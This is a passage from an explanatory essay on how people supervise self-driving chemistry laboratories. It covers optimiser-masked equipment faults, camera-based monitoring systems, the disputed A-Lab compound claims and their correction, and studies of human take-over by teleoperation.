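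Bayesian optimisation is less opaque than that, since an expert can inspect the fitted model's predictions. But the model changes with every result, so a supervisor who understood one choice of experiment may not understand a later one.

A language model that designs experiments is much harder to inspect, and its fluency makes its claims harder to judge. People normally judge information by cues such as its source, its age and whether other data conflict with it. Endsley pointed out that a confident answer in ordinary prose removes those cues. For example, a statement that a plate passed its quality check reads the same whether or not anyone had calibrated the instrument.

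Endsley doubted that people feel out of touch when they need to, so a supervisor may not realize they should look harder. Her analysis of 37 studies found a very weak correlation between how aware people thought they were of a situation and how they scored on objective measures. In a study of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% believed that the car's autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported that they had become more complacent.

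Most of this evidence comes from aviation and driving, and none comes from a chemistry laboratory. Her first irony, that artificial intelligence is still not very intelligent, was based on the chatbots of early 2023 and is now badly outdated. The other four do not depend on the first, and they predict that supervision gets harder as the systems become more capable.

Endsley's main remedy is a display that shows what the system perceives, how it interprets this, what it expects to happen and how well it is performing. She cites two meta-analyses in which such displays improved people's awareness. She has less hope for detailed explanations, because people making decisions in real time have no time to study them. This objection is weaker in a laboratory where a cycle takes hours. A screen could show each prediction beside the measured result, and a supervisor could look for a run of results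 that are all above or all below their predictions. But if the optimiser has already adjusted to a fault, its predictions will match the results and the screen won't reveal the fault.

### A fault that retuning hides

A masked fault is one whose effects the automatic system compensates for, so that results look normal. The following example is illustrative, with invented numbers. The yield of a reaction, in per cent, depends on the volume *d* of a reagent that actually reaches the vial, in millilitres:

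yield = 90 − 200(*d* − 1)².

The best volume is 1.00 mL, which gives a yield of 90. A worn dispenser delivers 1% less each day, so after *n* days it delivers 0.99ⁿ of the volume the software requests. The optimiser keeps retuning on recent results.

On the first day, a request for 1.00 mL delivers 0.99 mL, and the yield falls by 0.02 of a point. The optimiser tries nearby settings. Slightly larger requests give slightly higher yields, so it raises its request. If it keeps pace with the wear, its request after *n* days is 1/0.99ⁿ mL. The last column of the table is for a control sample, an experiment that the machine repeats with a fixed request of 1.00 mL.

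| Day | Share of the request delivered | Optimiser's request | Volume in the vial | Yield of the optimised recipe | Yield of the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 mL | 1.00 mL | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 5 | 95% | 1.05 mL | 1.00 mL | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.11 mL | 1.00 mL | 90.0 | 88.2 |
| 15 | 86% | 1.16 mL | 1.00 mL | 90.0 | 86.1 |
| 20 | 82% | 1.22 mL | 1.00 mL | 90.0 | 83.4 |

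After 20 days the yield is as good as ever, but the recorded recipe is 22% wrong. Another laboratory that copied it with an accurate dispenser would get a yield of about 80. If a technician replaces the worn dispenser on day 20, the next request for 1.22 mL actually delivers 1.22 mL, the yield drops by the same ten points, and anyone watching would blame the new part.

A real optimiser would lag behind the wear, but the lag would hardly help the supervisor notice the fault. If the optimiser's request were three days out of date, the vial would get about 3% too little reagent and the yield would fall by less than 0.2 of a point, which ordinary measurement scatter could easily hide. The optimiser hides the fault more effectively when it adapts quickly. One that weighted all results equally would adapt more slowly, and the contradictions between old and new results might look odd.

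Bainbridge warned that such "camouflage" can hide a trend until it is beyond control. If the dispenser in the example cannot accept a request above 1.25 mL, the optimiser reaches that limit on day 23. The yield starts to fall only then, more than three weeks after the wear began.

The optimiser can't mask a volume error in the control sample because, as with the control mixtures on Ginkgo's plates, it isn't allowed to retune it. How soon the error shows depends on the control's volume. Near the best recipe the yield curve is flat, so even a sizeable volume error barely changes the yield. Suppose the readings scatter so much that only a drop of three points would be convincing. A control at 1.00 mL, near the best recipe, takes 13 days to fall that far. A control fixed at a requested 0.80 mL, on the steep part of the curve, starts at a yield of 82 and loses more than three points in five days.

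Weighing the dispenser's output would reveal the shortfall without any chemistry. The log also contains a clue, because the requested volumes rise by 1% a day. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor their own variables for unusual changes, which here would mean the requested volumes. An optimiser that explores will vary its requests anyway, so the trend would be noisier than in the table. A person pipetting by hand might have had an earlier hint, since da Silva and colleagues mention that experienced scientists know how a pipette "feels" when something is off.

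A reagent that slowly loses strength, like the ingredient that spoiled within days in Volk and Abolhasani's reactor, would push up the requests just as a problem with the dispenser would.

Bainbridge thought automatic systems should fail obviously, because gradual decline, which may be a virtue in people, makes a machine harder to monitor. If a robot drops a vial and records a yield of zero, the false reading misleads the optimiser, but anyone who glances at the plot will see the yield fall from 90 to 0 in a single step. The supervisor can then delete the reading and repeat the experiment. A worn dispenser is harder to notice. The yields are still correct, but the recipes recorded beside them gradually become less accurate, so there is no single bad reading to delete. Errors of interpretation can be just as hard to notice, since software that misreads an X-ray diffraction pattern still returns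 a tidy answer.

### Cameras that check the robots

Engineers have begun to use software to detect some of these failures. Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* that most laboratory robots carry out each movement assuming it will succeed. Their system, built at the University of Liverpool, checks whether movements have succeeded.

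After the robot puts down a rack of vials or a plate of powder, a camera takes a picture. A vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, then receives a question such as whether the white rack is properly on its holder. It answers true or false and, if false, adds the direction of the error and whether the robot can correct it. The robot nudges a rack that has shifted sideways and takes another picture. If the rack has rotated, the run pauses and a person has to intervene.

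The researchers trained the model on 540 pictures, many of which showed racks and plates they had pushed out of place. It judged 97.9% of the test pictures correctly, up from 42.9% before this training. A conventional image classifier scored 86.3%. LIRA failed in five of 200 further trials, in which people moved racks and plates by hand to create errors. Zhou and colleagues blamed the failures on a cluttered background and a rack nearly the same colour as its holder.

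All of these errors were staged. The robot misplaced nothing during testing, and in one eight-hour run it completed 600 pick-ups and insertions without a failure. So nobody yet knows how well LIRA catches errors that arise on their own.

Another system from the same Liverpool group monitors the people and the room. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses cameras to look for missing lab coats and for people who might have collapsed, and infrared cameras to look for surfaces above a set temperature. The system gives spoken warnings, sends messages to staff and moves mobile robots out of the way.

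On recordings from the laboratory, the best set-up was right about lab coats 97.5% of the time and about possible accidents 97% of the time. The wording of the questions made a large difference. On lab coats, the same model scored only 74% when asked a single yes-or-no question, but 97.5% when asked a series of questions that included an open one about the person's clothes.

Deciding where to send the robots was harder. The best set-ups succeeded about 95% of the time, but only because the researchers had already removed unsafe places from the options. Without that filter, one set-up succeeded in only one trial in ten, and the models sometimes moved robots close to a fire. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues concluded that the models could usefully alert people but were not yet trustworthy enough to make safety decisions alone.

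Neither system would notice the worn dispenser, because the rack is straight and the chemist is wearing a coat. The vial holds 1.00 mL, but the recorded volume is 1.22 mL. Zhou and colleagues mention other vision systems that track liquid levels, and one of those might catch the discrepancy if it were programmed to compare the level with the requested volume. The laboratory would then have to act on that information. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, tests whether the actual outcome of one step leads to an appropriate next action.

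Bainbridge's question about failed alarms also applies to these detectors. For rare events that someone must catch quickly, Bainbridge suggested "alarms on alarms". A missed error could itself be rare. LIRA missed one of 40 staged errors. At that rate, if a robot misplaced one item in every 100, a misplaced item would get past the camera roughly once in 4,000 placements. One of the Liverpool workflows has 11 placements, so a laboratory that ran it once a day would have an undetected misplacement about once a year, instead of one every nine days without a camera.

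That is a large improvement, and some of the remaining errors would soon become obvious, such as when an instrument's needle misses its vial. But a supervisor who has watched LIRA catch 39 errors in a row is in the same position as the students who saw the aid catch ten faults out of ten. Most of those students overlooked the first fault it missed.

The figure of one in 4,000 also assumes that the camera is no more likely to fail when the robot does. In LIRA, the camera on the robot's arm both guides the placing and inspects the result, so a smear on the lens could make the robot misplace a rack and also obscure the mistake in the inspection image. A control sample does not depend on that camera, but somebody, or some other program, still has to look at a yield that has slipped from 90 to 88 in ten days and decide that it is worth investigating.

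## Checking the machine's conclusions in the A-Lab case

The A-Lab is the best-documented case of people checking a self-driving laboratory's conclusions. After each experiment, its software has to identify the substances in a powder, mainly from a pattern of scattered X-rays, which is harder than reading a yield. In November 2023 the laboratory's builders published a list of new compounds identified this way. Other chemists challenged nearly all of them, and the builders issued a correction more than two years later.

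### 41 compounds in 17 days

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The team took the targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal properties. The calculations predicted that each target would be stable or very nearly so, and the database marked each one as theoretical, meaning it was not in a standard catalogue of known crystal structures.

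For each target, software trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of starting powders. Robots mixed and heated them, and an X-ray instrument scanned each product for eight minutes. Two programs then interpreted the scan. The first was a neural network trained on simulated patterns, 200 for each candidate crystal, which included the kinds of distortion seen in real samples. A hundred variants of the network voted on what the powder contained, and the winning answer's share of the vote served as the confidence. The second program checked the answer by a method called Rietveld refinement and estimated the proportion of each substance in the powder. If the target made up less than half of the powder, another program proposed a new recipe.

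A wrong reading in this loop can do lasting damage. The A-Lab stops working on a target once the software finds that the target makes up most of the powder, so a false success ends the search, whereas Bayesian optimisation would run more tests near it. The laboratory also kept a list of reactions it had observed between pairs of substances, 88 by the end, and skipped recipes whose outcome it could infer from the list. This could cut the number of recipes to test by up to 80%, but a misidentified product on the list could make the laboratory skip a good recipe that nobody had tried.

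### Reading a powder pattern

The atoms in a crystal lie in evenly spaced layers. X-rays that scatter from successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles, given by

*λ* = 2*d* sin *θ*,

where *λ* is the wavelength, *d* the spacing between layers and 2*θ* the angle through which the X-rays turn. An instrument that measures X-ray diffraction sweeps through a range of angles and records a row of peaks. The positions of the peaks give the spacings. Their heights depend on which atoms sit in the layers, because atoms with more electrons scatter more strongly. If the powder is a mixture, the peaks of all its crystalline substances, which chemists call phases, lie on top of one another.

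Rietveld refinement starts from a guess. The analyst lists the phases that might be present and supplies a structure file for each, which says where the atoms are. A program calculates the whole pattern that such a mixture would produce and compares it with the measured one. It then adjusts the amounts of the phases, the sizes of their repeating units, the widths of the peaks and the background until the two patterns are as close as possible. The usual score for the remaining misfit is

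*R* = √[ Σ *w*(*y*ₒ − *y*꜀)² / Σ *w y*ₒ² ],

where *y*ₒ and *y*꜀ are the observed and calculated readings at each angle and *w* is a weight that usually shrinks as the reading grows. A lower score means a closer fit.

The program can only fit the phases on its list. If the list lacks the true phase but includes a similar one, the fit may still look good.

The score also doesn't reflect why a misfit matters. In an invented scan of 9,000 points, each point has 100 counts of background, and the peaks add another 100,000 counts in total. One model fits the scan with a score of 10.0%. A second model, identical except for an extra peak 50 counts high and 20 points wide where the data are flat, scores 10.2%. A program that compares only scores would rate the two models almost equally, but anyone looking at the graph would see that the second predicts a peak that isn't in the data. If only that peak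 distinguishes a new compound from an old one, its absence shows which of the two was made.

### Errors in 35 of 36

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues, solid-state chemists at Princeton and University College London, checked the A-Lab's results compound by compound. The A-Lab's builders had classed 36 compounds as full successes and seven as partial ones, in which the target made up less than half of the powder. The total is 43, not the headline 41, because it includes two compounds that people had finished by hand. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 full successes.

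| Error | Compounds affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits very poorly, often missing strong peaks | 18 | KMn₃O₆ |
| The structure file used for the fit differs from the predicted structure | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| The prediction puts different metals in separate positions, but nothing in the data shows that they are separate | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ |
| Other chemists had already reported the compound | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆ |

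The counts add up to more than 35 because many compounds had several errors. For 13 compounds, the only error was the lack of evidence for separate positions.

Two metals of similar size and charge in a crystal may each occupy their own regular positions (an ordered crystal) or share the same positions at random (a disordered crystal). A disordered crystal in which the proportions can vary smoothly is a solid solution. The Materials Project contains only ordered crystals, since its calculations cannot place a fraction of an atom at a position. A target can therefore be missing from the catalogue of known structures even though chemists made a disordered version of it decades ago. Leeman and colleagues think this happened in two thirds of the claimed successes.

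Five of the targets were compounds of lead, antimony and a third metal. Disordered versions of all five have been known since the 1980s. When the third metal is tin, the ordered and disordered versions are hard to tell apart with X-rays, because tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons. Leeman and colleagues could fit the A-Lab's X-ray pattern with the known disordered compound and some tin oxide, and they saw no reason to assume a new compound.

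For another target, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, X-rays could have shown whether the A-Lab had made the ordered crystal, which should produce an extra peak at 9.3°. But the lab's scans began at 10°, so even a careful check of the software's interpretation could not have settled the question.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They accepted that it had probably made three of its 58 targets, but other groups had reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

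They acknowledged that their own fits have limits. They reconstructed the data from published graphs, did not know the instrument's settings, and did not refit every compound. They did not claim that their alternatives were final.

### What an expert sees in Mg₃NiO₄

The magnesium nickel oxide Mg₃NiO₄ shows how such a check works. In the predicted crystal, the repeating unit is a cube with nickel at the corners and magnesium at the centres of the faces. Oxygen sits between the metals, as chlorine does in table salt. If the crystal is disordered, nickel and magnesium are spread at random over the corners and face centres.

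An expert first works out what the X-ray pattern would show if the crystal were ordered. The ordered cube has alternating layers, spaced half a cube apart. The metal in one layer is half nickel and half magnesium, and in the next it is all magnesium. At the angle where X-rays from matching layers reinforce one another, those from the layers halfway between arrive exactly out of step. If all the layers scattered equally, the X-rays would cancel and there would be no peak. But nickel, with 28 electrons, scatters X-rays more strongly than magnesium, with 12, so the cancellation is incomplete and a peak remains.

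The cube's edge measures 4.203 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and the X-rays have a wavelength of 1.541 ångströms. So sin *θ* = 1.541 / (2 × 4.203) = 0.183, and the peak should appear at 2*θ* = 21.1°. The A-Lab's pattern has no peak there.

The next question is what else could have produced the pattern. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the table-salt structure, with cube edges of 4.214 and 4.172 ångströms, and they mix in any proportion. The edge of a mixed crystal lies between the two and shifts roughly in step with its composition. The A-Lab's value of 4.203 therefore corresponds to

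(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 26% nickel.

The recipe contained 25%, so the sample had the intended composition, but its atoms were arranged at random. Chemists had studied such mixtures as catalysts for years. Leeman and colleagues added that another route might still produce the ordered crystal.

Someone checking this result doesn't need advanced mathematics, but does need to know that the missing peak matters and to think of the mixture of two common oxides as another possible explanation.

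The example also suggests that people, not just the machine, contributed to the error. After the robots failed to make Mg₃NiO₄, Szymanski and colleagues reground the product by hand and heated it to a higher temperature. They also write that they analysed the pattern manually when an automated refinement fitted badly, and that they fitted a disordered version of the target where they suspected disorder. So people appear to have changed the structure files in the table. Here they presumably noticed that the ordered structure did not fit, but they still counted the compound as a success.

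### The correction and a second 36

In 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded to the criticism in *Author Correction*. They re-analysed the patterns by hand and found that the platform was right about 36 of its 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive, because X-rays alone could not distinguish the target from known phases. They removed a further compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, from the study because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. They explained that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. Reviewers assessed the re-analysis, and the corrected paper reports 36 compounds from 57 targets, or 63%.

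These 36 compounds overlap with the 36 in the critique, but the two sets are not the same. Leeman and colleagues started from the 36 compounds that the original paper classed as full successes, which included the two that people had finished by hand but none of the seven partial successes. The correction started from the 41 compounds that the robots had made without such help, including the partial successes. Removing the one mistaken entry and the four inconclusive ones leaves 36. It would therefore be wrong to say that one group found errors in 35 compounds and the other then cleared 36 of the same ones.

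Da Silva and colleagues cite what appears to be the same A-Lab work as both a failure and a success.

The claim of novelty no longer stands, as Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge in their corrected paper that the same or a closely related composition had been reported earlier for many targets. Researchers still dispute whether the A-Lab made its targets at all, and much of that dispute depends on definitions. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, arguing that databases of calculated crystals cannot represent disorder. Leeman and colleagues had already rejected this argument, because order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic behaviour.

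Leeman and colleagues interpreted the diffraction pattern for the target Ba₂ZrSnO₆ as a mixture containing about 21% of a known disordered compound with exactly the target's composition, along with a known barium tin oxide and two starting materials. By their definition the synthesis failed, but by the corrected paper's definition the same interpretation could describe a low-yield success.

Other disagreements are about facts. For K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃, Leeman and colleagues fitted the X-ray pattern with a mixture of chromium oxide and a known phosphate that contains no chromium. If they are right, the chromium never entered the target crystal. An X-ray pattern is weak evidence of whether it did, because the pattern mainly reveals structure. Chemists can measure which elements a sample contains, but in a mixed powder most methods return an average over all the phases. Szymanski and colleagues instead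 estimated the composition of suspected solid solutions from the size of the crystal's repeating unit, as in the calculation for Mg₃NiO₄.

Szymanski and colleagues had the original data but were judging their own work, although reviewers then examined it. Leeman and colleagues, who were independent, had only copies of the graphs. There is fairly good evidence that the A-Lab often produced the intended composition in roughly the intended structure. For most targets, though, nobody has shown that it made the ordered crystal the database predicted.

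### A skill the checkers still had

Bainbridge called it an impossible task to supervise a computer that had taken over a decision because people made it badly. In the A-Lab, by contrast, engineers automated the reading of X-ray patterns because robots produce them faster than people can analyse them. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same Berkeley group, calls human analysis impractical at that pace, but also suggests that wrong interpretations may mislead an automatic decision-maker more than a human expert. People therefore had a sound standard for judging the software but lacked the time to apply it to every sample.

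Checking the A-Lab's conclusions required the skill that its software was meant to replace. The refinement program only minimised the difference between the calculated and measured diffraction patterns. According to Leeman and colleagues, an expert also judges whether the chemistry is plausible, decides which rival models to compare, and asks how the pattern bears on the wider research question. They argue that no fit score alone can show that a model is even roughly right.

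This supports Bainbridge's claim that automation leaves people with demanding work, but not her claim that their skill fades. Nothing suggests that the A-Lab's builders had lost theirs. They refined the badly fitting patterns by hand for the original paper, and later re-analysed all 40 reported successes. The case does not show whether scientists who train in automated laboratories will be able to do the same.

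The failure was one of oversight. Leeman and colleagues blame what they call positive testing, which is looking only for evidence that the target is present. They argue that because the catalogue of known inorganic crystals has some 200,000 entries, anyone claiming a new compound has to show that it explains the pattern better than any plausible known one. A supervisor who approves a fit because the curve roughly follows the data has only done a positive test. Complacency may have contributed, but nobody measured how closely the builders examined the fits that the software rated as good. The journal's peer reviewers did not stop the claim either.

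### Two experts for every scan

The Berkeley group has since changed both its software and its checking. Dara, the program that Fei and colleagues describe, looks for rival explanations. It starts with single phases that match some of the peaks and tests each by Rietveld refinement. It then adds phases one at a time, up to five by default, and stops when another phase no longer improves the fit by a set amount. If several combinations fit well, it reports and ranks them all. For a supposed solid solution, it can compare a single mixed crystal with a plain mixture of the ingredients. A person can then choose between the explanations, or a further measurement can distinguish them.

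The group used Dara for its largest published dataset. In *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), the A-Lab heated every possible pair of 46 common starting powders, for a total of 1,035 reactions. These produced 1,351 X-ray scans, for which the dataset contains 1,950 candidate refinements.

Researchers first accepted or rejected the refinement that Dara had selected, and flagged scans with too weak a signal so that the laboratory could repeat them. When an expert judged the software wrong, someone refined the pattern by hand. Two experts then independently scored every scan as 1 (an excellent fit), 2 (a good fit with small discrepancies) or 3 (a poor fit with at least one large phase missing or a lot of unexplained signal). If the two disagreed, a third arbitrated.

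The dataset involves a more modest claim than the 2023 paper did. Dara took its candidates from catalogues of known crystals, so nobody had to prove that a product was new. But a misread pattern could still matter. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) used the results to test the old rule of thumb that two solids begin to react at about two thirds of the lower melting point. Only 25% of the pairs had formed a product containing both ingredients at that temperature. If the software had often mistaken leftover ingredients for products, or the reverse, that percentage would be wrong.

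The most useful number for anyone running such a laboratory would be the share of readings that the experts overturned, but neither paper reports it. The dataset labels each refinement as automated or manual, so counting the scans whose accepted refinement was manual would give a reasonable estimate. The companion paper reports that the group excluded nine of the 1,035 samples because of poor refinements, and another 26 because the robots could not recover them as powder. The nine exclusions don't measure how often experts overturned a reading, because a reading that an expert corrected would have stayed in the analysis.

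Without knowing what share of readings the experts overturned, it is hard to say whether checking every scan was worth the effort. Scoring each of the 1,351 scans twice took 2,702 judgements, before any arbitration or manual refinement. A scan takes eight minutes, so if two experts each spent four minutes scoring it, the scoring would take as many hours as the measuring. Leeman and colleagues had warned that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if human analysis is its slowest step. Checking every scan was plainly necessary if the experts overturned one reading in five, but checking a random sample might have been enough if they overturned one in 500.

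Two experts can also agree on a wrong reading. The scale mostly measures how well the calculated pattern fits, and a good fit to the wrong phase misled people in 2023. Both experts presumably saw the proposed answer before judging it. Checking an answer is easier than naming the phases from the pattern alone, but it also makes a plausible mistake easier to accept, as when most of the students in the spacecraft simulation accepted a wrong diagnosis. A laboratory could test for this by giving some experts only the pattern and comparing their answers with those of experts who also saw the software's answer.

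Outsiders can at least repeat the check. Walters and colleagues published the raw scans and the ranked candidates for each, including those the experts did not choose. A chemist who doubts a reading in the Precursor Genome can therefore download the scan and refine it again, whereas Leeman and colleagues had to trace the A-Lab's earlier data from pictures of graphs.

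## Taking over when the system stops or misbehaves

When a robot arm stops halfway through a transfer, somebody has to decide what to do with the vial it is still holding, whereas a doubtful X-ray scan can wait on a server until a chemist has time for it. Fading skill is one reason that person might do badly. But even a supervisor in perfect practice who has not been following the run first has to find out what is going on.

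### From the alert to the restart

Suppose a robot stops at 3 a.m. while lifting a vial out of a heater, and a message wakes the student on call. The student has to find out whether the vial is in the gripper or still in the heater, whether the heater is on, and which samples are waiting behind this one.

The operator then has to work out why the arm met too much resistance and stopped. The gripper may have tilted the vial, someone may have put the heater back slightly out of place, or the contents may have boiled over and glued the vial to its holder. If they boiled over, the stop is also a chemical result, because it shows how this recipe behaves at that temperature.

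The right action depends on the diagnosis. Straightening the gripper would free a tilted vial but might snap one that is glued in. Written procedures help only with faults someone foresaw. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence".

The student must then carry out the action, either in person or by controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation). Bainbridge pointed out that a skilled operator can make a whole adjustment without waiting to see the effect of each move, while an unskilled one has to check after each move. If the result is odd, the unskilled operator cannot easily tell whether the process is faulty or the last move was a mistake. If the arm jams a second time, for instance, the vial may be glued in, or the student may have steered the gripper badly.

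Before restarting the system, the student has to make the software's records match the actual state of the lab. If the student carries the vial to the next station by hand but the software still lists it in the heater, the arm will go to the heater to fetch it. The vial may also have spent an extra hour in the heater. Unless somebody records that, the optimiser will treat the yield as the result of the planned heating time.

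In an emergency, the operator has to make the process safe before working out what went wrong. Bainbridge suggested that operators could "buy time" with responses they have practised until they no longer need to think. This takes frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and designers must understand the possible failures well enough to be sure the responses cover them all. If an emergency requires more actions than the operator has time for, the machine has to do some of them.

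### The picture in the operator's head

Learning the current state takes longer than reading the instruments, because the working picture that Bainbridge described consists of conclusions drawn from the readings, and those take time to reach. For example, a chemist running a reaction by hand may have noticed that the mixture thickened sooner than usual and already decided to add solvent in ten minutes and to distrust the next temperature reading. The log of an automated run might contain the same temperatures and the same rise in stirring power, but it would not contain those decisions, because nobody made them. A supervisor who opens the log at 3 a.m. has the same data as the chemist but has to draw the conclusions from scratch.

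Strauch describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one.

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris studied what happens when automation fails and a person has to take over. Participants did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that works out decisions from stored knowledge. The researchers varied how much control participants kept, and then the system failed. Participants who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

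Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people who watch a decision being made do not work through the information as they would if they were making it themselves. Distraction is a weaker explanation here than in the complacency experiments, since the participants had no second task to distract them.

They mainly measured slower decisions after the failure. A pilot may not have an extra minute to decide, but the supervisor of a laboratory with a two-hour cycle usually does. Being out of the loop would matter much more in a laboratory if it made supervisors choose the wrong action, and slow decisions are only indirect evidence that it does.

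Even a well-informed supervisor needs time to switch from monitoring to controlling. Bainbridge cited research showing that people need this time even when they choose when to take over, whereas the student on call has to take over whenever the system stops or misbehaves.

### Steering a robot from a distance

The most direct evidence about take-overs in self-driving laboratories comes from the teleoperation study by Wu and colleagues, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the University of Nottingham. It deals mostly with carrying out the action.

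The operator watches live video from a camera on the robot's wrist and steers with a 3D mouse, a knob that can be pushed, pulled, tilted and twisted. The further the operator moves the knob, the faster the arm moves. The gripper can shift in three directions and rotate about three axes. In the "coupled" control scheme, the knob controls all six movements. In the "decoupled" scheme, it controls the three shifts and one rotation, and four separate keys control the other two rotations.

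Six men with little experience of teleoperation tried both schemes on three staged faults, in 86 trials. In the first fault, a robot had stopped partway through moving a vial from one holder to another, and the operator had to finish the move. In the second, a vial holder was missing, and the operator had to find it and put it in place. In the third, the robot had dropped a vial, and the operator had to tilt the gripper, pick up the vial and deliver it, which required all six movements. A trial counted as a success only if the operator finished without causing a collision, overstretching the arm, leaving the permitted area or pressing hard enough to trigger the robot's force protection.

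Success on the interrupted transfer rose from 71% with coupled controls to 86% with decoupled ones. The vial fits snugly in its holder and has to come out straight, so a slight accidental twist of the wrist can jam it. Success also rose by 6 percentage points for the missing holder and 22 for the dropped vial. Wu and colleagues report overall success rates of 70.5% with coupled controls and 80.4% with decoupled ones. This gain is smaller than expected from the three separate gains, perhaps because they averaged over operators rather than trials.

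These success rates are weak evidence that the decoupled controls are better. The 71% and 86% correspond to 10 and 12 successes out of 14. Given six failures in 28 trials, two equally good schemes would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time.

The evidence on speed is stronger. In successful trials, the decoupled controls cut the average time by 25.6 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 37 seconds. The *p*-value was 0.031, the lowest possible for this test with six people. That value occurs only when all six differences point the same way, so every operator was faster, on average, with the decoupled controls.

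About one attempt in four failed, typically because the operator caused a collision, a jam or an overstretched arm on top of the original fault. For someone planning a laboratory, these failures may matter more than the difference between the controls.

The second experiment studied learning. Eight people, again mostly beginners, each made 12 runs using the decoupled controls to steer the arm around obstacles until a marker on the screen lined up with one on the platform. In the first two runs, fewer than half succeeded. Most failures came from overstretching the arm or moving it into a singularity, an arrangement of the joints in which the gripper can't move freely in every direction. The operators said they had been concentrating on speed and avoiding collisions. From the third run they grew more cautious and took longer, and on the sixth run all of them succeeded.

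Before the seventh run, Wu and colleagues showed the operators two routes and asked them to copy each one three times, alternating between them. The shortest route changed position and angle together. The other was twice as long but split the movement into simple stages, starting with a lift to clear the obstacles. Failures returned on the seventh run, presumably because people were now attending to the route rather than the limits of the arm.

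| Runs | Success | Average time | Average distance travelled | Length of the route shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6, no route shown | 64.3% | 77 s | 598 mm | – |
| 7, 9 and 11, copying the short route | 66.7% | 43 s | 387 mm | 375 mm |
| 8, 10 and 12, copying the staged route | 76.2% | 39 s | 373 mm | 755 mm |

The times and distances include only successful runs. The success rates match 27 successes in 42 attempts, 14 in 21 and 16 in 21, so they appear to cover seven of the eight operators.

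The operators were much faster after seeing the routes, but by then they had also had six runs of practice, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. They did not really copy the staged route, since they travelled only half its length. Wu and colleagues suggest that the route taught them how each movement of the controls moved the robot, and that they then found their own short cuts.

In a separate demonstration, an operator used the system to clean up a simulated spill, throw away sharp waste and wipe a to-do list off a whiteboard, without causing any new errors. This shows that the arm can do varied jobs, but one successful session is weak evidence of how often an operator would succeed.

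Wu and colleagues acknowledge the small samples, inexperienced operators and simplified faults. The study also omits much of what makes a take-over hard in Bainbridge's account. Participants didn't have to decide whether the gripper or the chemistry had caused a vial to stick. None had been asleep or had spent months watching a machine that never needed intervention, and none were retested later to see how much of the skill they had kept.

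It does show why rare faults are a problem. A laboratory that needed a remote rescue twice a year would take nearly three years to give one supervisor a sixth attempt. Until then, the supervisor would still be at the stage where the operators often failed, and would have six months between attempts to forget what they had learned. Six practice runs at the average pace, however, would take less than eight minutes in total.

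### Does more automation make a take-over worse?

If people lose track of a process because the machine makes the decisions, the more decisions it makes, the worse they should do at taking over when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, built the argument in steps, starting from the observations that automation helps, that it can fail, and that people may respond poorly when it does. The disputed step is that a higher degree of automation, with the machine doing more of the sensing, deciding and acting, makes the response worse.

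The main evidence for it is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, later defended. The experiments involved tasks too different to put on one scale, so the researchers used ranks. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the automation by how much it did and by how well people performed with it. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which, when there are no ties, is

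*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*),

where *C* is the number of pairs of versions that both rankings put in the same order and *D* the number they put in opposite orders. If four versions give six pairs, and people did worse with the more automated version in five of them, *τ* is (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67. The researchers counted versions as tied when the difference between them was not statistically significant.

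While the automation worked, performance rose with the degree of automation (average *τ* = 0.51). After a complete breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand, performance fell as the degree of automation rose (average *τ* = −0.34). Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and five of those showed the decline. The result was statistically significant on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.03), but a two-sided test would give a *p* of about 0.06.

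The effect looked far stronger in experiments where the extra automation extended from analysing information to choosing actions, with an average *τ* of −0.90 after a breakdown. This could be important for self-driving laboratories, because a closed loop chooses its own actions by definition. But the figure seems to come from just two experiments, both by the group that ran the spacecraft simulations with students.

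Some of the experiments in the meta-analysis are closer to laboratory work. Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm, and their study showed the greatest benefit from automation in routine work and the greatest loss of awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which used a simulated control task, instead showed awareness improving with more automation, and its *τ* for performance after a breakdown was almost exactly zero.

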